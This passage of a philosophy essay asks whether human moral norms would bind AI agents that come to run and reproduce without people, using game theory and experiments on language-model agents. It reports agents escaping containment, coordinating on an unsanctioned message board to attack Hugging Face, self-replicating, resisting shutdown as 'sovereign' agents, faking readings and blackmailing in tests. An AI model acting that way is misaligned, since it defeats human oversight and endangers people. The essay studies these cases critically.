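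Even if it does, such a replicator would pass only half of the reproduction test, because it could copy itself but not make the boxes it runs on. Zhou and Freeman expect it to double within days. If it doubled every three days, one infected box would become about a thousand in a month, but the growth would stop when vulnerable boxes ran out. People manufacture the boxes, plug them in and pay for the electricity. A virus similarly copies itself using a cell's machinery, which it can't build.

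Such parasites also create a difficulty for premise (1). A replicator on people's television boxes needs humans, but humans don't need it. If two sides share an ecological system only when each needs the other, the replicator already doesn't share one with us, and human norms have no force for it, even though it would disappear within days of a general power cut. A defender could say that it is enough for one side to need the other, but then the agents at the river would share an ecological system with any human who needed them. Roden's definition has a similar problem, because a parasite contributes nothing to the Wide Human and so doesn't belong to it, yet can't function outside it.

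### Selection

People still do most of the selecting among AI systems. Companies decide which models to develop further and which to retire, much as dog breeders decide which dogs to breed. Companies also use AI models, under human supervision, to help build newer models.

Anthropic's experiments included something like inheritance. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, instances of a small model read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Natural selection would also require the more successful instances to leave more copies, which could happen if replicators spread across home devices at different speeds.

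But selection of that kind might not make AI systems more independent. Replicators would last longest if the owners of their host machines never noticed them, so selection would favour those that fitted best into human homes and networks. In the same way, tapeworms lost their ancestors' ability to live outside a gut and will probably never regain it. Selection could make AI systems more self-sufficient only in places where self-sufficiency helped them to reproduce, such as an abandoned industrial site.

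### Agents that organised themselves

AI agents have already organised themselves on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next. About 1,200 of the agents found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. The agents developed conventions for pausing work, vetoing it and marking who was responsible for it. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments that would give the others information. About 700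 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that some agents refused to join in, and it warns against seeing loyalty or fear of death in what the others did. Even without such feelings, the agents divided their labour in a way nobody had designed. That is some evidence that AI agents could develop shared practices of their own, and so perhaps a form of life in Wittgenstein's sense.

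The agents' activity on the board isn't evidence that they were materially independent, because OpenAI launched them in batches and supplied their computing power. Activity fell after many of their runs ended. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. The founder passed on its notes and its role, but OpenAI supplied the successor and its budget. Prisoners of war in the 1940s similarly ran lively markets with cigarettes as money, though nearly everything they traded came from rations and Red Cross parcels.

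### Agents that pay their way

Some researchers have proposed economies in which AI agents trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished between agent economies open to the human economy and those sealed off from it. They expected an open one to emerge if nobody intervened. Even a sealed one would be separate only financially, because the agents would still run on machines that people supplied.

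The same applies to agents that earn the money they run on. In February 2026 the developers of a platform called Conway claimed to have made an AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* reports this claim, citing *Sovereign Agents*, a study by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were still limited in February but have advanced considerably since. If the developers' claim were true, such an agent would still depend on the people who run its servers, just as a tenant who pays rent still depends on a landlord. It would also contribute to the human economy, so by Roden's definition it would be part of the Wide Human.

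The abstract in CNAS's *Reports* begins with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations in summer 2026. Hayum calls those agents "persistent". He worries more about "sovereign" agents, which would acquire computing power, replicate across networks and resist shutdown to survive. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described this as the difference between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

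Hayum describes three ways in which an agent could become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, or it could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. In each case, the agent's purpose still starts from a human request. Nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face attack to target the company, but Wijk and colleagues think they did so mainly to learn how the test OpenAI had set them was scored. So their overall aim still came from people, even though they chose the means themselves. A population could pass the test of purposes more fully if its aims changed over generations until they had little to do with any human request, which is also how human purposes came to differ from those of earlier apes.

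Warnings about AI swarms usually concern control rather than independence from people. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Even that swarm would need people to keep the internet running. When failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to a software bug, a router installation and a network-capacity problem, all of which people repaired.

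### How much separation is enough

Suppose one population of agents generates its own power but buys chips from humans, and another makes its own chips but runs on the human grid. Neither is clearly more separate from humans than the other. Anyone who thinks that norms lose their force as separation increases has to say how much each kind of dependence counts, and premise (1) includes no way to weigh them.

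It is also unclear whether agents count as independent once they could do without humans, or only once they actually do. Roden speaks of a *capacity* to function independently. Suppose the river agents have learned to make the lubricant but keep buying it because the human product is cheaper. If the capacity is enough, human norms have already stopped applying, and a supplier who delivers lubricant on credit has no moral claim to payment. If the agents must actually do without humans, they are still bound by those norms but can release themselves by cancelling the order. Agents with a thirty-year stock of spare chips raise the same question, since they will need humans again but not soon.

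Dependence can also become one-sided, for example if the town comes to rely on the agents for electricity while the agents need nothing from the town. If sharing requires mutual need, the agents would owe the townspeople nothing, even though they could cut off the hospital's power. Most people think having power over someone's life gives you more responsibility for them.

If the norms weaken gradually as AI agents become more independent, smaller benefits would presumably be enough to override them. Agents that depended wholly on humans might be allowed to risk a townsman's life only to save other lives, while half-independent agents could risk it to save a month's output. It is hard to see why buying fewer spare parts from humans should make his death easier to justify.

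Or the norms might hold in full until the agents reach some threshold. The threshold could be somewhat arbitrary without being absurd. Many countries set the voting age at eighteen, even though people mature gradually, because age is a rough guide to judgement and judgement matters to voting. A threshold of independence would likewise have to be a guide to something that matters to whether killing is wrong. Contractarians could set the threshold at the point where cooperation stops being beneficial, but two equally self-sufficient populations could fall on different sides of it if one was easier to sabotage.

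There may also be no way to tell when a threshold has passed. Roden concedes in his later paper that the disconnection thesis has no criteria for when disconnection occurs. Only agents can disconnect, so recognising a disconnection requires recognising an agent. Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" being that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, this being could never predict what it would believe or want after its next change. It would therefore have no use for concepts such as belief and desire, and humans who relied on those concepts might not recognise it as an agent.

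Roden grants that a being anything like this may be impossible, and he uses the example to warn that our idea of agency may not apply far outside our own surroundings. The river agents are less puzzling, because they argue in English and an inspector could trace their power lines and read their parts lists. But if stranger systems appeared, people might be unable to tell whether human norms had stopped applying to them, even if premise (1) were true.

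### Assessing what nobody can predict

Roden thinks people have at least a prima facie duty to assess what their technical work may bring about ("accounting"). A posthuman world might be wonderfully good, or it might involve the rapid extinction of all humans. The alternative to accounting, "discounting", is to consider only how technology will affect humans and their modestly enhanced relatives.

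However, accounting may be impossible in advance. Roden thinks disconnection would probably be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it would result from a process over time and nobody could infer its nature from the starting point, before the process had run its course. He gives the example of nineteenth-century logicians such as Frege and Boole, whose work later helped make programming languages possible. No forecaster of their time could have predicted how much that would change the world.

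Roden thinks people might still be able to judge posthumans. After one disconnection, people could use what they observed to predict others of the same type. If the separation was gradual, some beings might be able to communicate with both humans and posthumans. So he argues that people who want to assess posthumans have an interest in creating them, or in becoming posthuman, where this would make posthumans easier to understand.

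This seems to get the duty backwards. If a chemist can find out whether a compound explodes only by heating a ton of it, she can avoid the danger by not making the compound. Her duty to assess what she does doesn't require her to make the compound just so she can assess it.

Roden considers a related objection from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that might cause extensive harm. Nobody can show beforehand that a disconnection will go well, so the principle seems to forbid bringing one about. Roden replies that if the principle ruled out every option with uncertain long-term effects, it would rule out almost every decision about technology, including decisions to give a technology up. He concludes that a reasonable version should require some evidence of possible harm. Since that evidence would appear only when a technology was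 close to producing a disconnection, he thinks people have to get close enough to see it.

The reply is a good argument against a blanket ban on research, because nobody in Boole's position could have known what to avoid. It is less convincing now that researchers can test parts of the process separately. *RepliBench* and Anthropic's experiments measured steps towards replication while AI systems still depended on people for every chip. Such tests give only partial warning, because they provide little evidence about whether machines could manufacture other machines. But they let people learn something about a disconnection without causing one. Hayum also recommends studying sovereign agents in secure environments, and he wants the United States to prepare in case prevention fails.

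In his later paper, Roden also argues that people can't settle in advance who should decide whether to create posthumans, because the decision could change whose views count. That may be true of later generations, but people alive now can still object to an experiment that might kill them.

### What the makers owe

The limits of prediction may excuse the company's engineers for not foreseeing that the agents would divert a river, but not for leaving the agents running through a bankruptcy without asking what they might do. Similarly, the officials who released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to control beetles could not have listed every native animal that would die from eating the toads, but they could have found out what else the toads would do before releasing them.

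War on the Rocks draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or answer for. On Roden's account, people who build systems that might one day live without them will always face such a gap. But people who know they can't foresee the results of their work have a reason to be more careful, for example by keeping a way to switch the system off.

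The people who made the agents still have moral duties, whatever position we take on the agents' own duties. The makers have human needs and a human life form, and they live in a human ecological system. They depend on other people, who can punish them, so contractarian norms apply to them. They can reason about what they do, which is enough for Kant, and the townspeople can judge them by human standards without the doubts that arise about machines. Ruse denies that any moral norm has objective authority, but his view doesn't exempt the makers any more than it exempts anyone else. If premise (1) is true and the agents owe the town nothing, their makers had even more reason to make sure before the bankruptcy that someone could turn the agents off.

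## Would a separate AI ecology produce different norms?

Even if some AI systems came to run, repair and reproduce themselves without people, their norms might turn out much like ours. Perhaps any agents that have to live with one another end up forbidding lies, theft and killing. The claim that human ethics would stop applying to these systems would then overstate the effect of separation.

Whether an AI ecology would produce different norms matters most on views like those of Flanagan and colleagues or Thompson, which tie norms to a population's needs or way of living. If the agents should be judged by their own norms, whether draining the river was wrong depends on what those norms are. The question matters less for Kant, who would say that agents whose norms permitted lying were mistaken. Even if the agents' norms matched human ones, they might not protect the town. France and England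 both forbid theft, but a thief in Lyon breaks only French law. Similarly, the river agents could have a norm against killing that protected only river agents.

### Richards on alien moralities

Richards thinks that a radically different evolved morality is impossible and that people cannot even coherently imagine one. In *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), a reply to his critics, he assumes that natural selection, acting on families and groups, gave humans an urge to promote their community's welfare. Culture then supplies beliefs about who belongs to the community and what is good for it. He compares the urge to syntax and the beliefs to semantics. An Inca priest who sacrificed a young woman every year for the sake of his people could therefore be acting morally, even if her death did them no good.

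Greg Priest explains on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* that Darwin made a similar distinction. Darwin thought that any social species that became intelligent enough would develop a moral code from its social instincts, but that the code's content would depend on the species' surroundings. On Richards's scheme, Darwin's hive-bees would be moral if they killed their brothers for the good of the hive. Ruse and Wilson disagree with Richards partly about what counts as a different morality. They would call the bees' morality radically different, whereas Richards could call it the same morality combined with different beliefs about what a community needs.

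Richards also says that people who lose all concern for others and adopt "if it feels good, do it" as their highest moral principle would be moral in name only. By the same reasoning, AI agents with no concern for any community would have no morality, so they would not be a counterexample to his view. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but less reassuring, since the argument gives no reason to think such agents are unlikely.

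Richards says that people naturally recognise kin by likeness and closeness, but learned later from tradition and reason that skin colour, religion and nationality are superficial compared with common humanity. This cultural learning is the important part for the town, because the agents at the river would have to learn that the difference between machines and humans is superficial too. Reasoning alone might not be enough. Richards describes someone who works out that a beggar at the door needs help, but who will give money only if he also feels that the beggar belongs to his community. The agents could likewise work out exactly what the town needs and not be moved to help.

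### Why cooperation sometimes spreads

The argument for convergence from game theory depends less on how morality is defined. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied which behaviors spread through a population when the successful ones leave more copies or attract more imitators. Their models apply equally to genes, habits and software.

Skyrms's *Evolution and the social contract* (2007) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. If pairs form at random in a large population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, so defectors do better and take over. Cooperation can survive only if cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. Skyrms argues that every explanation of cooperation in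 a real prisoner's dilemma depends on some way of making this happen. Kinship is one example, because relatives tend to live near one another and behave alike.

Axelrod's explanation relies on repeated dealings. A player using the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies whatever its partner did last. Skyrms compares it with constant defection when there is a 60% chance of another round after each one. These are the total payoffs a player can expect:

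| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

A player does best by using the same strategy as its partner, so a population can settle on either tit for tat or constant defection. Tit for tat does better on average only if more than two thirds of the population already play it, so a population that starts evenly divided ends in universal defection.

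The same game can therefore produce two very different societies, depending on how they start. AI systems descended from models that learned from human writing might begin with enough cooperators, while systems that evolved from random programs might not. Skyrms also describes how a few cooperators could get started among defectors, if the long-run game has this structure. For example, they might recognise one another by a signal that nobody else uses. Agents running the same model could probably do this easily, but they would learn to cooperate only with their own kind.

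*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies the case for convergence directly to AI, arguing that evolving AI systems would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things, and that cooperation becomes more useful as safety and wealth increase. It adds that extra resources bring diminishing benefits, so advanced societies may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. By this reasoning, agents that already had enough cooling water would gain little by taking a river. But a person can consume only so much, whereas an agent that can copy itself can always turn more power and cooling into more agents.

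### Dividing a cake

Skyrms also used game theory to ask where the idea of fair shares came from. Two strangers have to divide a cake, and each names the share they want. If the shares add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose they can ask only for a third, a half or two thirds.

Suppose two members divide a resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If everyone asks for half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who asks for two thirds gets nothing, and one who asks for a third gets less than the others, so equal division is stable. A population in which half the members ask for a third and the other half ask for two thirds is also stable. The modest members always get a third. The greedy ones average a third too, because they get two thirds when they meet a modest partner and nothing when they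 meet another greedy one. Someone who asks for half succeeds only with modest partners and averages a quarter, so asking for half cannot spread from a small start, even though everyone would be better off if everyone did it.

Skyrms concedes that when strangers meet at random, too many starting populations end in the unequal state for the model to explain norms of equality very well. A little positive correlation removes this problem. Suppose a fraction *e* of meetings are between members who make the same demand and the rest are random. In the unequal population, a rare member who asks for half can then expect

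1/4 + *e*/2

of a cake, while the others still average a third. Asking for half begins to spread once *e* exceeds one sixth. Skyrms makes only a modest claim for the result, calling it "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of the concept of justice.

Correlation can also work against fairness. Greedy members do best by avoiding one another and looking for modest partners. Skyrms notes that when unlike types meet more often than chance, even spite can evolve, which is behaviour that harms the actor but harms others more. One strain of the bacterium *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains but not itself, though making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. A few poisoners can't take over in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can in a dish, where neighbours stay put. A line of AI agents at one site might similarly gain by wrecking a neighbouring line's machines, even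 if doing so also caused itself some harm.

Equal division depends on more than correlation. The parties must have no way to tell who should ask for more, such as a visible difference between them. They must also lose equally if they fail to agree, and the number of claimants must stay fixed while they divide the cake. AI agents could easily violate all these conditions.

### When agents can copy themselves

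Suppose two agents share a power supply equally, and then one copies itself. If all three now get equal shares, that agent and its copy together hold two thirds of the supply, up from half. A population of these agents would need a rule against copying for gain, or a rule that gave shares to lines of descent instead of individuals. Human inheritance law has a mild version of this problem. If a man dies after one of his sons, the law must specify whether that son's three children divide their father's share or each receive as much as a surviving uncle.

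Copying can also make cooperation easier. Two exact copies that face the same choice with the same information will usually choose alike. When they do, each gets 3 by cooperating or 2 by defecting in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, so both do better by cooperating. If agents can merge their memories and aims, they could settle some disputes by becoming one agent, as quarrelling firms sometimes do. A shared memory would let every agent know who had cheated. Agents that could read one another's records might have little use for privacy norms, but they would need very strict norms against tampering, since one forged record could mislead all of them.

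Differences in power change the bargain. In Skyrms's game, both players get nothing if together they ask for more than the whole cake. But an agent powerful enough to keep 40% of the cake after a failed negotiation has no reason to accept a third. Power could also vary much more among AI agents than among people, because one agent might run on a single old chip and another on a whole data centre.

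Punishing the individual offender would often make little sense among identical copies. If a thousand copies run the pumps, and each has a 1% chance on any day of faking a reading to save itself work, about ten readings a day will be false. Dismissing human workers who did this would usually help, because they were probably less honest than their colleagues and their dismissal would deter the others. But a copy that fakes a reading is no less honest than the rest, so if the agents replace the ten offenders with fresh copies, they should expect about ten more false readings the next day. Deletion also won't deter the remaining copies if none of them minds being replaced by another copy.

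Retraining the model that all thousand agents share would work, but it would alter about 990 agents that did nothing wrong that day. Most people would call that collective punishment, which has some precedent in human law. In medieval England, men belonged to groups of about ten that had to bring any member who committed an offence to court or pay a fine. Punishing individual agents would make sense again once different experiences had made some copies more honest than others.

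These examples suggest that separate AI systems would probably develop strange norms about identity, shares and punishment. They give less reason to expect strange norms about honesty, since the agents would still have to rely on one another's reports.

### Experiments with language-model agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would develop a shared convention without being told to. In the main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember its last five meetings but didn't know it belonged to a larger group. Populations of all four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter, and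 all except Llama 2 did so within about fifteen rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents' interactions sometimes biased which letter they settled on. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, too close to half to show a preference. By the third meeting they favoured M, because they responded differently to histories of success and failure that were identical except that the letters were swapped. Whole populations then tended to settle on M. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

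Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, to measure what proportion could overturn an established convention. The proportion needed ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 population to 67% in one Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 agents could abandon the weaker convention even without these added agents. In a comparable experiment with humans, the threshold was about 25%. These results count somewhat against convergence, because even similar models differed greatly in how firmly they held to a convention. But the choice of letter wrongs nobody, and agreeing on a name is very different from agreeing not to kill.

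An experiment on cooperation comes closer to moral norms. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played a public goods game for twenty rounds in groups of four. Each agent received ten coins a round and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each coin an agent put in brought back only 0.4 of a coin to that agent. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 16 coins, but an agent that kept its coins while the other three gave everything ended with 22.

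Muralidharan and colleagues argue that high contributions alone don't show that a norm exists, because agents might be imitating one another or hoping for favours. So they privately asked each agent what others typically gave and what an agent *ought* to give, then showed it the answers in later rounds. They used four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Asking these questions raised average contributions in all four, by between 0.58 and 1.39 coins. Agents' answers also converged over time, though less on what they ought to give than on what others gave.

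Agents that gave one coin less than the amount they said was right tended to give about a fifth of a coin more in the next round. GPT-4o-mini did not show this pattern, and a quarter of the time it named no amount as right. Group discussion was much more effective than bad peer ratings at getting agents that had given too little to correct themselves. When the researchers introduced disruptive agents, the other agents' expectations recovered faster than their contributions.

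Some agents also enforce norms on one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed "metanorms" through conversation. A metanorm, in Axelrod's sense, is a norm of punishing those who fail to punish offenders. The survey also describes Evolutionary Agent, a system in which agents that conform better to social norms are more likely to reproduce. Its designers chose the initial norms and the direction in which they should develop, so its results can't show which norms would evolve without those choices.

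The other experiments have a related weakness, because the researchers decided what the agents would gain and lose. Ashery and colleagues rewarded matching letters and told each agent to maximise its own points. Muralidharan and colleagues gave their agents different levels of cooperativeness at the start. In a separate ecology, the payoffs would come from things like power cuts and worn-out pumps. The models had also learned from human text, which includes a great deal about cooperation, punishment and even public goods games. A model that contributes eight coins may be doing what people in such texts do. These experiments therefore show that populations of agents shaped by people in these ways can form conventions and cooperate, but not that agents without this human influence would.

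### What the agents would inherit

AI systems that learn from human text could carry human norms into a separate ecology. They might keep promises there as emigrants keep cooking the food of their old country. But human text describes cruelty as well as kindness, so they might carry over cruelty too.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models learn the whole range of ways people deal with each other. They sort these into the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four kinds: treating a group as one, deferring to rank, taking equal turns and trading at a price. Most everyday writing is cooperative, so models are usually cooperative too. But people have often coerced others when they had much more power or felt threatened, and models may do the same in similar situations. They explain blackmail by AI models in simulated tests this way. They think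 further training makes such behaviour less likely but doesn't remove what the model has learned about it.

If Sornette and colleagues are right, what the agents inherited from humans might not protect the town when it most needed protection. The agents are stronger than the townspeople and want something they have, and human history has many examples of stronger groups using coercion in that position. However, Sornette and colleagues offer an argument and no experiment of their own. They also say little about the fact that people often write about coercion to condemn it, so a model trained on accounts of unequal treaties has probably also been trained on text that calls them unjust.

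Sornette and colleagues think that morality varies with circumstances, except for a core concern to limit suffering and keep society viable. They base the concern about suffering on the capacity for pain, injury and death that humans share with many animals. AI systems might lack that capacity. If they do, the concern about suffering could have the least basis in their own lives, even though it belongs to the most stable part of human morality on this account.

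Selection might gradually remove a norm against draining towns' water supplies. Suppose 99% of AI agents refuse to do this, and the other 1% gain enough cooling water to make 5% more copies than the rest in each generation. If copies inherit their parents' attitude, the agents that drain towns' water will be the majority after about 95 generations, which would take less than two years with a new generation every week.

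The agents may be able to prevent this by checking, before they switch on a successor, whether it has kept the values they wanted to pass on, which human parents can't do. Digital copies can also be exact, so a norm that placed no burden on the agents might last indefinitely. The danger is greatest for norms that burden the agents and benefit only outsiders, such as a norm against taking the town's water.

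### Agents that evolved values of their own

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) welcomes the prospect of agents whose values did not come from us. The thesis argues that a moral agent must be autonomous and respond to moral reasons, and that AI systems normally fail to do both at once. A machine might give the right moral answers only because it defers to someone else's judgment, and an agent whose designers fixed its values is generally not autonomous. Gudmunsen therefore thinks the most promising way to create artificial moral agents is to let them evolve.

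The purpose would be to give humans a point of view outside their own. Gudmunsen thinks people can correct one another's individual biases, but need non-humans to correct the biases all humans share. Intelligent aliens would be better for this, but humans haven't encountered any.

Evolved agents that had never learned from human text would also be a much better test of convergence than the agents at the river. If they came to think it wrong to lie or kill, that would be real evidence that social life leads to such norms. Agreement from the river agents would be weaker evidence, because they could have picked up the norms from human text. But the results would be hard to interpret. The evolved agents would count as moral agents in Gudmunsen's sense only if they responded to moral reasons, so people would need a way to recognise a moral reason in an unfamiliar moral code. If people recognised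 only reasons like their own, they would find convergence whatever norms had evolved.

### Fair to one another

Even if convergence does occur and the agents at the river are honest, divide power fairly and never kill one another, they could still drain the river. The citizens of ancient Athens chose many officials by lot so that ordinary men could share in government, but they also owned slaves. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had rules for pausing and vetoing one another's work, which helped them coordinate but did not protect the company.

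The cake game shows how such an arrangement could last. Suppose the agents ask one another for half but ask humans for two thirds, and humans have learned to ask agents for a third. A human who asks an agent for half gets nothing. An agent that asks a human for only half gives up a sixth of the cake. Neither gains by changing its demand alone, so equal division among the agents can exist alongside unequal division with humans. Everyone can work out what to ask for just by seeing which group the other belongs to, even if the difference between the groups has no moral importance.

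Norms between agents might still extend to humans as a by-product. An agent that is honest with everyone doesn't have to work out whom it may deceive, and people often feel bound to be decent to strangers they will never meet again. Selection could preserve such a broad habit if it put agents at little disadvantage. The experiments by Ashery and colleagues and by Muralidharan and colleagues can't show whether AI agents would do this, because their agents interacted only with one another. A more relevant test would let a population of agents develop norms, then give the agents something to gain by harming simulated people who had no part in making those norms.
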